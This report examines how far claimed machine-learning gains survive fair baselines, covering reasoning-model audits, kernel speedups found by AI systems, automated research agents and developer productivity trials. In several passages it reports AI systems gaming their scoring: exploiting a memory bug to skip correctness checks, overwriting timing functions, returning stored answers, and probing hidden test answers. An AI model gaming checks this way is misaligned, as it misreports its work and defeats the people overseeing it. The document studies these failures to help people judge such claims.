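The most relevant recent audits concern language models that reason through problems step by step. After pretraining, developers train these models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems itself and receives a reward for correct answers.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested publicly available models on mathematics benchmarks under standard conditions. They first measured how noisy the benchmarks were. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. When they ran the same model repeatedly with different random seeds, its scores on the small benchmarks had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Moving a model to a different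 computing cluster could change its AIME'24 score by as much as 8 points. A paper that reports one run per model can therefore show a large gain by luck.

The retest averaged ten runs on each of the small benchmarks and used well-chosen settings for every model, including the starting models. Eight of the RL-trained models were meant to improve on the accuracy of small "distilled" models, which had already been trained on a stronger model's outputs. Five showed no significant improvement, including the three Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%. Two improved modestly on AIME'24, but their gains did not carry over well to the newer AIME'25. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly, by about 8 points on each.

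A gain that isn't statistically significant may still be above zero. One of the five, STILL-3, averaged 34.7 on AIME'24, compared with 28.7 for its starting model, and scored 1.7 points higher on AIME'25. In such a case, a forecaster should assume a small, uncertain gain.

Other gains held up well. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples generally improved models across the benchmarks, including the newer one. OpenThinker scored 26.0 on AIME'25, where the standard instruction-tuned model scored 7.3. RL also helped when it started from a model without such training. Oat-Zero, an RL method, raised a base model's score on the MATH500 benchmark from 64.3 to 79.4. That was a real improvement, but it was still below the 82.9 scored by the developer's own instruction-tuned version of the same model.

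In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven RL papers that had spread widely on social media. Most of the papers reported a score for the model before RL that was well below its official score or its score on Hochlehnert and colleagues' standard test. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model had in a correctly run test. RL may have taught these models mainly to put their answers in the format the grading program expected, which a better prompt could also have done.

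One of the seven papers reported that even random rewards raised a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, though they often failed with other model families. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links conflicting results like these to how well the model already suits the task.

The faulty baseline in a newer audit came from a software bug. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, examined methods that mix SFT and RL instead of doing SFT first and RL second. To save memory, training programs often split a batch into smaller pieces and add up their gradients before updating the weights. Since September 2024, a widely used library called DeepSpeed had been passing on only the first piece's gradient in one common configuration. The model therefore learned less from each batch, and no error message appeared.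 A second, smaller bug gave some examples too much weight.

Fixing both bugs raised the SFT baseline's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. With RL added afterwards, the corrected baseline averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, ahead of all five mixed methods. The best of these, SRFT, had reported 53.2. SRFT's own SFT baseline had a different problem, a learning rate ten times lower than the other teams used. Better settings cut SRFT's lead over SFT alone from 7.6 points to 2.1. On tests outside mathematics, SRFT still led the full SFT-and-RL baseline by 62.5 to 59.9.

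Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the mixed methods, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. Relying on published scores probably didn't favour their conclusion, since LUFFY, the one rerun method with a complete set of published mathematics scores, averaged 50.1 in its own paper and 46.3 in the rerun.

| Audit | How the auditors chose claims | Number tested | Fairer baseline | Gains that survived | What remained |
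|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Relevant papers at two conferences | 108 papers surveyed | Best competition entries | 3 papers beat them; more did on short queries | No trend on the main task |
| Yang and colleagues | Models available in one toolkit | 5 | Tuned older method | 1 | About half the gain in score |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | Papers at leading conferences | 7 of 18 | Simple methods and a tuned linear model | 1 in part | Inconsistent lead |
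| Rendle and colleagues | Results on one benchmark | All newer published results | Tuned matrix factorization | None | Baseline ahead |
| Musgrave and colleagues | Metric-learning papers | Many | Same conditions for all | Few | Marginal at best |
| Narang and colleagues | Changes to the Transformer | Many | Standard design, same codebase | A minority | Mostly from minor changes |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Efficient-training methods | 6 | Full learning-rate decay | None | About zero |
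| McGreivy and Hakim | Mostly highly cited, simpler problems | 10 | Efficient solver, equal accuracy | 3 | 7-fold, from 1,000-fold, in two cases |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Public RL versions of distilled models | 8 | Starting model, repeated runs | 1, and 2 in part | About 8 points for the best |
| Chandak and colleagues | Popularity on social media | 7 papers | Properly measured starting model | Unclear in most | Below zero in several |
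| Limozin and colleagues | Methods sharing a training set | 5 | Corrected SFT, then RL | None in mathematics, 1 elsewhere | 3.8 points behind for the best |

### Why real gains may not add up

Multiplying the speedups from several papers can give a wrong estimate of a year's progress in training methods, even if each speedup is real against a fair baseline, because each paper measured its method without the others.

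Armstrong and colleagues tested whether gains add up by switching standard techniques on and off in one search engine. Kharazmi and colleagues quote them as finding that improvements were "additive on average" but not always, and that the benefit of one technique depended on which others were in use. Lin later cited the work as dispelling the idea that gains add up, which goes further than the quotation does.

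Kharazmi and colleagues found that gains from newer techniques were much less additive. They applied nine techniques for diversifying search results to 71 existing systems, which they sorted into weak, medium and strong. The most successful technique significantly improved 95% of the weak systems, 69% of the medium ones and 30% of the strong ones. It had an advantage because it used the TREC judges' own list of subtopics for each query. Techniques that used no subtopic list tended to make strong systems worse. An ideal reordering of the same documents scored 24% higher on average than the techniques did, so the strong systems still had room to improve.

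In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter (2026) set up a public contest to train a model for tabular data to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible. One record combined several changes and cut the training time from 54.4 minutes to 10.1, a 5.4-fold speedup. The team then tested six of the changes by adding each one alone to the old program and removing each one alone from the new program. Dividing the training times gives two speedups for each change, and comparing them shows how that change interacts with the others.

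| Change | Speedup when added alone | Speedup within the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate ten times higher | 1.73 | 3.23 |
| Faster attention code | 1.40 | 2.21 |
| Wider model with fewer attention heads | 1.19 | 1.53 |
| 16-bit arithmetic in training | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| 16-bit arithmetic in evaluation | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Faster 32-bit multiplication (TF32) | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| Product of all six | 4.2 | 9.4 |

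Multiplying the speedups measured by adding each change separately gives less than the actual combined speedup of 5.4, and multiplying those measured by removing each one gives far more. Changing the learning rate helped far more alongside the other changes than alone. Faster 32-bit multiplication gave a speedup of 1.21 alone but no measurable benefit alongside the other changes, probably because a program that already uses 16-bit numbers has few 32-bit multiplications left to speed up.

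The two values below 1 are not evidence that those changes did harm, because training times for the full set varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, more than either difference. The record also included a change to the order of operations inside the network that has no row of its own, and this may explain part of the gap between 4.2 and 5.4.

These interactions can make a list of individually correct gains misleading in either direction. A paper that introduced TF32 to the old program could correctly report a 1.21-fold speedup, but a lab already using 16-bit arithmetic would gain almost nothing from it. Raising the learning rate is ordinary tuning, not a new method, so Öztürk and colleagues' headline 81-fold speedup, from 74 minutes to under one, includes a good deal of tuning of the starting program.

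In the same contest, timing the baseline again lowered the speedup of a later record. That record added two changes and cut the median time from 7.57 minutes to 3.88, a speedup of 1.95. When the team reran the earlier program 41 times, its median was 6.06 minutes, which lowers the speedup to 1.56 and the retained share to 67%. With only one of the two changes, a simpler normalization step, the program took 6.32 minutes, which is faster than the original baseline time but slower than the rerun. The rerun needed almost the same amount of training data as before, so the difference between the two baseline times probably came from the machines. If the newer record also happened to run on slow machines, 1.56 is too low.

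If ten improvements each give a real 1.2-fold speedup and the gains multiply fully, the total is 6.2-fold. If overlap removes half of each gain on a log scale, the total is 2.5-fold. A forecaster can't determine from ten separate papers which figure is closer to the truth. The best evidence is a comparison between a single run that includes all ten improvements and a tuned run that includes none.

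### Which figures can be pooled

The failure rates in the audits are probably higher than the failure rate among all claims, because people tend to check what they already doubt. Suppose that 30 of 100 published gains are false, and that auditors test 60% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones. They would test 18 false claims and 14 true ones and report a failure rate of 56%, almost twice the real rate. The actual audits give reason to expect some such bias, since Lin looked for weak baselines and Chandak and colleagues chose papers whose results had surprised people. An audit that confirms every claim is also less interesting to publish.

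Selection can also hide failures. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could test only the methods they managed to reproduce, and the 11 they couldn't reproduce may have been worse. Even with a sound baseline, if researchers try several versions of a method on a noisy benchmark and publish the best score, a careful retest will usually give a lower one.

McGreivy and Hakim's 79% is less exposed to selection bias than most of these figures because they tried to include every relevant paper. But it is a rate of weak baselines rather than false claims, since three of the ten networks they retested kept an advantage. It also can't be averaged with Yang and colleagues' 33%, which counts only baselines below the median of an old competition. That median is a much lower standard than an efficient modern method.

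Pooling the audits gives a survival rate between 12% and 32%, depending on what is counted. Six audits in the first table give a definite number of tested methods: those of Yang, Ferrari Dacrema, Kaddour, McGreivy and Hakim, Hochlehnert, and Limozin. Of their 41 methods, 5 (12%) clearly kept a gain. Counting partial successes raises the total to 9 (22%). Also including the six supervised models from Hochlehnert and colleagues' study, which the table leaves out, makes it 15 of 47 (32%).

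The 41 results are also far from independent. The five methods Limozin and colleagues examined were all compared with poor versions of the same SFT baseline, and several papers inherited the same bug, so we can learn little about five separate research teams from their failures. Prabhu worked on both Hochlehnert and colleagues' audit and the audit with Chandak and Goel, which reused scores from the first. Kaddour and colleagues' audit and Wen and colleagues' optimizer tests both include Sophia.

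The sizes of the reductions are even harder to combine. SRFT kept 28% of its lead over SFT, and the two 1,000-fold solvers also kept 28%, but the match is a coincidence because the first figure is a share of percentage points on a set of tests and the second is a share of a logarithm of running time. Converting SRFT's points into a speedup would require measuring how much longer the baseline must train to gain the same points, and the baseline might never gain them.

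Retained shares can reasonably be averaged when they come from the same kind of method and use the same measure, such as the training needed to reach a given pretraining loss. A baseline error shared by several results should count only once, and failures should stay in the average. For training methods, this leaves mostly the optimizer tests as evidence of how much claimed gains shrink. The wider record is more useful for judging how likely an unchecked comparison is to be weak, which depends on the claim. A 1,000-fold speedup over a solver nobody tried to make fast deserves much more suspicion than a 1.2-fold speedup over a baseline that a rival team tuned.

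## Checking improvements found by AI systems

Some claims are about improvements that an AI system found by itself, such as a faster program, a better training recipe or a research result. The baseline can be weak here too. Another problem is that these systems usually generate hundreds of candidates and keep whichever gets the best automatic score, so they will find flaws in the scoring as readily as real improvements.

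A forecaster has to establish whether the gain is real and, separately, how much of it the AI contributed. An AI system can make a program twice as fast with a change that a random search would also have found using little compute.

### Faster programs and faulty scoring

Most of these claims concern kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). Training a model consists largely of running kernels, so faster ones save money. In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that rewrites operations from PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, as custom kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system on KernelBench, a public set of 250 such tasks. It matched or beat ordinary PyTorch on 186 of them. The median speedup on those 186 was 1.52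 times, and some operations ran at least 50 times as fast.

Even without cheating, the measured speedup depended on the baseline. PyTorch can compile a program before running it, which often makes the program faster. On whole-network tasks, the median speedup was 1.29 over ordinary PyTorch but 0.92 over compiled PyTorch. The typical AI-written version of these networks was therefore slower than what a user could get from PyTorch's built-in compiler.

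Sakana soon had to correct the announcement. In a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana apologized and promised revised results.

In one exploit of this kind, the scoring script runs the original program and leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. The new kernel requests memory for its own output, happens to receive the same block, and returns it without computing anything. The script finds that the two answers match and records a running time near zero. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes removing one such result by hand after noticing that it was far too fast.

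Some tasks allow large speedups without any exploit. One task asked for the mean of a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. That mean is always 1 divided by the length of the list, so a program that simply returns this constant is correct and extremely fast. METR filtered out 45 of the 250 tasks, mostly because their outputs were too small, too uniform or barely dependent on the input.

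Sakana's researchers published their own reassessment in September 2025 (Lange, Sun and colleagues, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the flawed tasks. On a log scale, 1.49 is 35% of 3.13, but the drop comes from excluding tasks, not from retesting the same ones. On the researchers' own stricter benchmark, the system's kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. The system could therefore speed up kernels, but the largest reported speedups were false.

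Ordinary PyTorch is still a weak baseline for a leading lab, which has engineers who write optimized kernels by hand. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) addresses one cause of this weakness, which is that earlier evaluations did not turn on TF32, the slightly less precise number format that appeared in Öztürk and colleagues' contest. Recent NVIDIA chips can multiply 32-bit numbers up to eight times faster in TF32 than at full precision, and PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code. An AI-written kernel that used TF32 internally therefore looked much faster than the reference, though it only matched what practitioners routinely get.

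With TF32 turned on and hidden test inputs added, the best model's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, according to a summary by the AI company Turing. That is a retained share of −36%, but it exaggerates the failure because an engineer would keep PyTorch's version wherever it was faster. METR's average counts such tasks as 1, while the 0.88 average can't, since it is below 1. The practical speedup was at least 1, and above 1 if the model's version was faster on any task.

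AI systems cheat on these tests at widely varying rates. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common fault was doing the arithmetic at lower precision than the task required. In 134 submissions the agent had overwritten the functions that measure time. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a cheating rate of 39% on 38 kernel tests for a human-designed agent, and lower rates for its AI-designed successors. It is now common to tell agents not to cheat. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes adding explicit rules to every agent's prompt after some kernels turned out to compute the answer once and then return a stored copy.

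Newer claims tend to have better controls. As of October 2026, *ForgeKernel* (2026) reports an average speedup of 5.54x on 26 kernels. On a second benchmark, hidden tests carry 80% of the weight, and the results include cases where the new kernel was slower. The flaws that inflated Sakana's figure may be absent here, so the same discount need not apply. But the 5.54x is relative to the benchmark's official scoring baseline, and a forecaster would need to know how close that baseline is to an expert's best kernel.

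### Savings in a company's own systems

A company that measures a saving in its own operations avoids most of these problems. The best-known case is AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the better ones become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule the system found had been running in Google's data centres for over a year and recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. The system also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

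In both cases, the baseline was the code Google was already using, which it had strong reasons to make efficient. A program that returned stored answers would have been useless for training Gemini. Google reported these figures itself, but I see no reason to discount them for a weak baseline.

Kernel speedups need to be converted into savings in total training time. If a kernel takes up a fraction f of the training time and becomes s times as fast, the training time falls by f × (1 − 1/s). A 23% kernel speedup that cuts training time by 1% implies that the kernel took up about 5% of that time. Reading the 23% as a speedup of training as a whole would overstate the gain about twentyfold. The announcement gives no whole-system figure for its largest speedup, up to 32.5% on a kernel called FlashAttention.

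If a lab's methods normally become three times more efficient each year, as in the earlier example, a 1% saving in training time equals about three days of ordinary progress. AI would have to find another 1% saving about every three days to double the pace.

By 2026 Google was selling AlphaEvolve to other companies, and Google Cloud says that the payments company Klarna used it to double training speed. Both this and the 1% saving at Google could be accurate, since Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement. A forecaster interested in the leading labs should give much more weight to the 1% figure.

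### What the same budget would have found

A researcher can use an equal-search-budget test to separate an AI system's contribution to a reported improvement from the effect of searching at all. The researcher runs the AI system and a much simpler search method with the same starting program, information, scoring and budget of money, trials or time, then compares their best results, ideally on data that neither search has used.

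Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared two simple searches with more elaborate systems. Independent sampling asks a language model for many programs independently and picks the best. Sampling in rounds shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully. On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, with a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, on four problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Sampling in rounds also beat AIDE, an agent built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions.

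Results depended heavily on the information given to each system. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result on one geometry problem in all three runs with its standard prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three runs with a minimal prompt. On another problem, AlphaEvolve and the other searches had all improved a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem, every search they tested reached 0.3482. That improvement was about 20 times as large, and it came from the reformulation rather than the search software.

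The simple searches used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these results compare two ways of using a language model. They are a reason to doubt the value of elaborate search software, but not the value of the model. They suggest that other labs could get similar gains without that software.

The simple searches don't always match the more complex systems, either. AlphaEvolve, probably with a much larger budget, found an arrangement of 593 spheres for a problem on which both simple searches reached only 438. In *JAXBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote kernels for Google's own AI chips, with up to 144 attempts per task. Independent sampling produced a working kernel for only one of five tasks, so its average speedup was 1.07, counting each failure as 1. A search that fed back results from earlier attempts averaged 2.43, and one with extra context averaged 3.82. Autocomp, which is designed for this kind of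 work, averaged 3.79. When most first attempts fail, a fair simple baseline has to use feedback from the failed attempts.

Measuring what the language model adds requires a comparison with a simpler search that doesn't use one. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project made this comparison possible. Its agent repeatedly edits the training code for a model of about 50 million parameters to lower the loss, which fell from about 0.991 to about 0.978 bits per byte in fewer than 100 trials. Much of what the agent can change is ordinary settings, which researchers could tune automatically long before language models.

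*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine search methods, giving each 24 hours of GPU time and running each three times. The classical methods could vary 14 settings within fixed ranges. TPE estimates which regions of the settings produce good results, CMA-ES repeatedly shifts a group of trial settings toward the better ones, and random search picks settings without using earlier results.

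| Search method | Uses a language model | Best loss, average of three runs | Gain over the starting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | No | 0.9873 | 0.0037 |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | Yes | 0.9814 | 0.0096 |
| CMA-ES | No | 0.9785 | 0.0125 |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.9770 | 0.0140 |
| TPE | No | 0.9768 | 0.0142 |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | In part | 0.9739 | 0.0171 |

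Random search achieved about a quarter of the Opus agent's gain, and TPE achieved all of it. I would call the agent and TPE tied, because the difference of 0.0002 is at most a tenth of the variation between runs, though Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agent fell short. The best result came from combining the two approaches, with the language model choosing the settings in about 30% of trials.

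The test favoured each side in some ways. The 24 hours did not include the time the language model spent generating its answers, which helped the agents. The researchers set the ranges for the 14 settings by hand, which gave the classical methods some human knowledge. But the wide ranges hurt random search, since more than half of its trials ran out of memory. Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, so a newer one might win outright.

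All these searches trained a tiny model for five minutes at a time. The optimizer tests showed how much the best settings can change with model size, so a lower loss on the tiny model is weak evidence of a gain in a large run, whichever search method found it.

### Research results from teams of agents

Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers go beyond tuning. In the first, from April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The score is the share of the gap a method closes between the weak teacher's performance (0) and the performance the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers (1). Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Two human researchers had spent seven days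 tuning four earlier methods, and their best score was 0.23.

The agents spent 800 hours searching in total, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would spend 112. Nobody reported how well the four older methods would have done with 800 hours of automatic tuning.

The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they gradually optimized against the test data. One tactic was to train the same method with many random seeds, keep the model that happened to score best, and use it to train the next. Agents also extracted hidden answers by changing their prediction on a single example and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.

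Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even when nobody cheats. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top score will be about 5 points too high on average. Gideoni and colleagues saw something similar when they searched for better ways to make a small model answer competition mathematics questions. The accuracy of every automatically chosen design fell by more than 10% between the questions used for selection and a new set. The accuracy of a simple majority vote fell by about 5%, probably because the new questions were harder.

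The remedy is to test on new data, as Anthropic did with the agents' methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. So the 0.97 was not just luck, though how much of the gain carried over depended on the task.

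Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 has apparently not been tested in production. The researchers suspect they measured the large model's preferences too crudely for the method to work. One failed attempt with a lower-scoring method is weak evidence that nothing would transfer, but the experiment has not yet shown a gain at production scale.

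The strongest case from the second half of 2026 is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. This time the agents never saw the test questions, and a separate monitor had to approve their code before each run. The researchers also held back one benchmark for each behaviour.

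For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents hadn't seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents rerunning a method hoping for a lucky score. None of these 39 cases produced a reported method.

The comparison with people is much less reliable. The study collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing results. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues say biases it upward. The size of the agents' advantage also depends on the human baseline. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. Yet the agents' best method was only 20%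 better than the best human proposal. A figure that is the best of many attempts should be compared with another figure chosen the same way.

The methods may also have weakened the model's general abilities, which the headline results don't reflect. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged these abilities, but their test could miss a drop of around 10 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within its margin of error, but drops in all ten are hard to attribute to chance.

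The study includes a test closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the winning solution, which used about 2,400 examples, as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. Forecasters can't treat that figure as a speedup, because the two procedures did not reach the same result. The search also optimized for this audit, while production training has to serve many other purposes.

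Even so, I would discount the main finding only slightly. The agents found methods that worked on new tests and on somewhat larger models, which is more than most human-written papers in the earlier audits could show. We still don't know how much faster the agents were than people with the same budget.

### Where the correction should be small or upward

Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case for applying no discount. A proof-checking program verifies each logical step, so a poorly tuned baseline or a lucky run can't inflate the result. The reader only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. However, a valid proof does not show that a particular search system was needed to find it. Gideoni and colleagues cite later work in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

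A test understates what an AI system can do if the system is poorly set up. The original KernelBench experiments found an average speedup of only 1.05x. METR spent about four engineer-weeks on better prompts and a better search, and reached 1.81x using models from the same period.

A gain from ordinary tuning may also deserve full credit. It must be subtracted from a claim about a new optimizer, but not always from a claim about how much AI speeds up a lab. If nobody at the lab would have found time to tune a program, and an agent does it overnight, the whole saving is due to AI. METR estimated that optimizing a program with o3-mini, a model from early 2025, paid for itself after the program had run for 27 hours on one GPU. Human kernel engineers are too expensive for jobs of that size.

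AI systems can also tune the baseline. A sceptical reader no longer needs a specialist with a free month to tune the old method, and could instead give an agent, or the combined search that did best in Ferreira and colleagues' test, the same budget the new method had. This saves people's time but not computing power, so it will help more with small programs than with billion-parameter training runs. If researchers do this routinely, future claims should need smaller discounts than past ones.

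### Questions to ask of an AI-found improvement

- What did the improvement replace? Code that a company was already running at great expense is a strong baseline. With a benchmark's reference program, try the standard fast settings first, such as compilation and TF32.
- Is the speed physically possible? Each chip has a maximum rate of arithmetic and of moving data, and a kernel that appears to exceed it must be skipping work. *SOL-ExecBench* also uses these limits as a fixed target to measure kernels against.
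- Could the system see or change the scoring? If so, somebody should have read the winning code and rerun it with a separate script and new inputs.
- How many candidates did it try, and on which data did it choose the winner? Use the score from fresh data. If there is none, assume that the reported gain is too high, especially if it is small compared with the variation between runs.
- How much of the whole job does the improved part take up, and has anyone tested it at full size? A result from a small model should enter a forecast as a possible gain, with some chance that it vanishes.
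- Who chose the problem and supplied the hints? Work that people did in setting up the search will not speed up just because the search does.
- What would the same compute have achieved with random search, and with a good classical tuner?

A forecaster can use the answer to the last question by dividing the agent's speedup by the baseline's. Suppose that an agent makes a program 1.5 times as fast, and that with the same budget random search reaches 1.2 and a classical tuner 1.4. The agent's advantage is 1.25 over random search but only 1.07 over the tuner, which is 17% of its full gain on a log scale. The relevant figure is 1.07 for a lab that already tunes its programs automatically and 1.5 for one that would have left the program alone. If nobody has run the comparison, the forecaster should carry both ends of that range through the forecast instead of picking a point inside it.

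## Correcting reports that AI makes researchers more productive

When an AI agent speeds up a program, anyone who has the old version can time it again, but a lab can't rerun last month without AI to get a baseline for a productivity claim. Companies and researchers therefore rely on figures that are easier to collect, which are staff estimates of their own gains, counts of lines of code, or the time people take on a chosen set of tasks.

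These methods can produce very different estimates even if everybody measures accurately. METR describes a person who spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Suppose the week has 40 hours and AI makes no difference to the other 36. Doing all that work by hand would take 36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours, so the person can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But without AI, this person would never have built the website. If the website is worth as much as eight hours of ordinary work, the week produced 44 hours' worth of value instead of 40, or 1.1 times as much. The number of lines of code might have tripled, and an experiment that timed only the ordinary tasks would have found no speedup.

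METR calls the 3.9 a change in speed and the 1.1 a change in value. The change in value is much closer to labour uplift.

### METR's 2025 trial

Early experiments mostly found that AI made programmers faster, but they used artificial tasks or counted outputs that AI can inflate, such as lines of code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR designed to avoid both problems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked an average of five years on large, well-known open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour.

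Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, writing longer code or splitting a job into pieces could not make AI look better. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 tasks they completed took two hours on average.

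| Estimate of AI's effect | Change in time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

AI slowed the developers down, but they finished the study believing that it had sped them up. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the extra time ran from 2% to 39%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though their forecasts of which tasks would take longest matched the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6.

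Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues thought the setting contributed to the slowdown, because these developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects were large, with many unwritten conventions. They warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

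### Why METR could not simply repeat it

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (a speedup of 1.22) and the new ones took 4% less (a speedup of 1.04). Both confidence intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the estimates unreliable for a separate reason.

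A trial like this needs developers who will do half their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 many refused. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to refuse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

To see how much this can matter, suppose a developer has one such 20-hour task, which AI cuts to 2 hours, and another 20 hours of small tasks, which AI shortens by 4%. All the work takes 40 hours by hand and 21.2 with AI, a speedup of 1.9. If the developer submits only the small tasks, the experiment measures a speedup of 1.04. But a developer who would never have spent 20 hours on the large task by hand has gained less than 1.9, for the same reason as the person with the website.

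METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Some developers didn't finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime, so they couldn't say how long a single task had taken.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound. The bias may not be enormous, since only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have dropped out, but the missing developers include the heaviest AI users, who most resemble the staff of an AI lab. A reanalysis of the data by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, fits this account. It estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit from AI, though the 12% still covers only tasks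 that developers were willing to risk doing by hand.

METR has considered paying more for shorter experiments and giving everyone the same fixed task. Its comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 used a fixed task, but it avoided refusals only because everyone was given an AI model.

### What staff say about their own productivity

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals because respondents only have to imagine working without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported a 3-fold gain in speed. METR also asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2. The median estimate of value was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

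One of the value questions was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. Redwood Research calls this kind of gain parallel, as opposed to the serial gain of having the same people work faster. Doubling the staff helps less than doubling everyone's speed, because more people have to coordinate. The answers about copies should therefore have been higher than those about time, but METR didn't clearly find that. Respondents may not have thought carefully enough about the questions to distinguish them.

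METR had other reasons for caution. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Seven respondents gave answers of 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Knowing about it could have made them more accurate or too cautious.

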